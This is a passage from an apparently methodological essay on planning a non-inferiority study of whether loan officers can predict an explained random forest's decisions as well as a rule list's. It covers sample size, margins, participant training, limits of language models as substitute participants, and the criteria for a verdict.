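The result is 2 × 0.237² × 2.927² / 0.10² = 96.2, so each group needs 97 people, or 485 in all. *Practical guide to sample size calculations* (Flight and Julious, 2016) gives a more general form of the formula and notes that the conventional level is a stricter 2.5%. Using that level raises z₁ to 1.960 and the group size to 119.

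The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If people with the forest really score .03 lower, a gap too small to matter here, each group needs 197 people for the same chance of passing at the 5% level. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of .173, which gave them 89% power with 50 people per group. With .237 in both groups, the power would have been about 68%. Their figure comes from 20 test cases, but using 40 would reduce the number of people needed per group only from 97 to about 90, because most of the variation is between people. A pilot study should measure the spread before the researchers set the group sizes.

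The margin is partly a matter of judgement. Sealed Envelope's guidance in *Power (sample size) calculators* is to choose the largest difference that would be acceptable in practice, as long as it is no larger than the benefit that the standard treatment reliably has over a control. Axelsson describes a stricter guideline of at most half that benefit. Here the standard is the visible rule list, and the control is someone who knows nothing about the model and scores .50. A margin of .10 therefore meets the stricter guideline if people with the rule list reliably average at least .70. This margin is fairly generous by medical standards, at 0.42 standard deviations compared with a median of 0.35 for trials with continuous outcomes in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*. Halving it to .05 would require 385 people per group.

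A group can also pass the test when nobody has understood anything. In Baer and colleagues' study, the two groups with the least accurate explanations passed when compared with each other, although both scored close to chance. Some medical researchers add a placebo group to check a trial's assay sensitivity, which is its ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Writing about such trials, Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023) warn that if the standard treatment fails, a new treatment can pass easily, but the result is worthless. In the bank's study, people who know nothing would average 50% on the balanced test, so the researchers can check directly that the rule-list group scores well above that.

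### Who takes part and how long they practise

The study should use the people who will work with the model, such as the bank's loan officers. Their knowledge of lending cannot by itself raise their scores on the balanced test, but it may help them make sense of an explanation. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified birds with an AI's help, and wrong explanations did the most harm to non-experts. Results from lay people may therefore not apply to loan officers.

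Few banks could spare 485 officers, so the researchers could run the full study with lay people and a smaller one with officers. The smaller one would probably be inconclusive. With 40 officers per group, the explained forest would pass only if the officers using it averaged no more than about .01 below those using the rule list.

Practice should be much longer than in most experiments. Baer and colleagues gave people 20 practice cases, and the median participant finished the whole study in about 12 minutes. The group with fully correct explanations was above chance by the seventh practice case, but its task had one simple rule. Twenty ordinary loan applicants would include only about two on whom the forest and the rule list disagree. A better plan would be to give people 200 practice cases with feedback over several days, and to test them after the first 20 and again at the end.

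Long studies lose participants, and some of those who stay stop trying. This makes it harder to find the expected difference in an ordinary experiment, but in a non-inferiority test it can produce a false pass, because careless people score about the same whatever model they see. Axelsson also warns against replacing missing results with a person's last score, which tends to pull the difference towards zero. The researchers should check that people understand the task before assigning them to groups, pay them for correct predictions, and analyse the results twice, once for everyone assigned and once for only those who completed the training.

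### Language models as participants

A study of this size is expensive, so researchers may want to use language models in place of people. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat an experiment in which people judged explanations and predicted an app's outputs about drink-driving limits and chemical safety. The best models reproduced six of its nine statistical conclusions. They did best on predicting outputs and worst on people's confidence. The researchers concede that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

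*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. That is a serious fault in a study meant to show that a difference is small. Several studies also found that language models' answers vary less than people's. If the standard deviation were half as large, the formula would call for 25 participants per group instead of 97, and the result would look far more certain than it was.

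The proposed study also tests whether explanations help more with one model than with the other, which is an interaction between two factors. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions.

These figures come from older language models, but more capable ones would not necessarily be better substitutes for people. The study measures the limits of people's memory, patience and arithmetic, and a model that can trace an applicant through hundreds of trees does not share those limits. The simulated participant in *Rules or Weights?* forgets facts and saves time, but its designers tuned it to the people it imitates. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues more broadly that language models cannot stand in for people in situations too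 far from their training data.

Language models are more useful for preparing the study. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to compare explanations on a large scale, and presents the results as a reason to invest in human studies, not as a replacement for them. The bank's researchers could do the same to choose which explanations of the forest to test on people. They could also read the models' reasoning, as *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) does, to find out whether different groups of people might interpret a question differently.

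Simulated answers could also contribute to the main result if the researchers correct them. In what Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, researchers collect answers from both people and a language model, estimate how the two differ, and adjust the model's other answers for the difference. Under explicit assumptions, this gives unbiased and more precise estimates from the same number of people. The gain may be small if the model predicts people poorly, and the bank would still need a human sample.

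### What would count as an answer

The researchers should publish their criteria before collecting data, because authors often present inconclusive trials as support for non-inferiority. They first check that the rule-list group reliably averages at least .70. If it does not, the study gives no verdict. Otherwise, they subtract the rule-list group's average from the explained-forest group's and calculate a 90% confidence interval, which matches the one-sided 5% test. With 97 people per group and a standard deviation of .237, the interval extends about .056 either side of the observed difference:

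| Example of an interval | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| −.06 to +.05 | Yes | Any shortfall with the forest is smaller than .10 |
| −.25 to −.14 | No | The shortfall is larger than .10 |
| −.15 to −.04 | Undecided | People do worse with the forest, but perhaps by less than .10 |

Baer and colleagues would call the third result a meaningful reduction, because it rules out equality but not a shortfall of .10. The rule used here is stricter and requires as much evidence to answer "no" as to answer "yes".

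An overall "yes" requires a "yes" on both forward and counterfactual simulation. Even if the groups are truly equal, the chance that two tests with 90% power each both succeed could be as low as 80%. Raising the power of each test to 95% raises that minimum to 90% and requires 122 people per group, if scores on the two tasks vary equally.

A "no" would apply only to the explanations the researchers tried, and a different method might do better. Any result would also cover only one pair of models, so other teams should repeat the study with other data and newly trained forests. Results may also differ between the two tasks. If people passed on forward simulation but not on counterfactual simulation, the bank could trust its officers to anticipate the forest's decisions, but not to tell refused applicants what to change.
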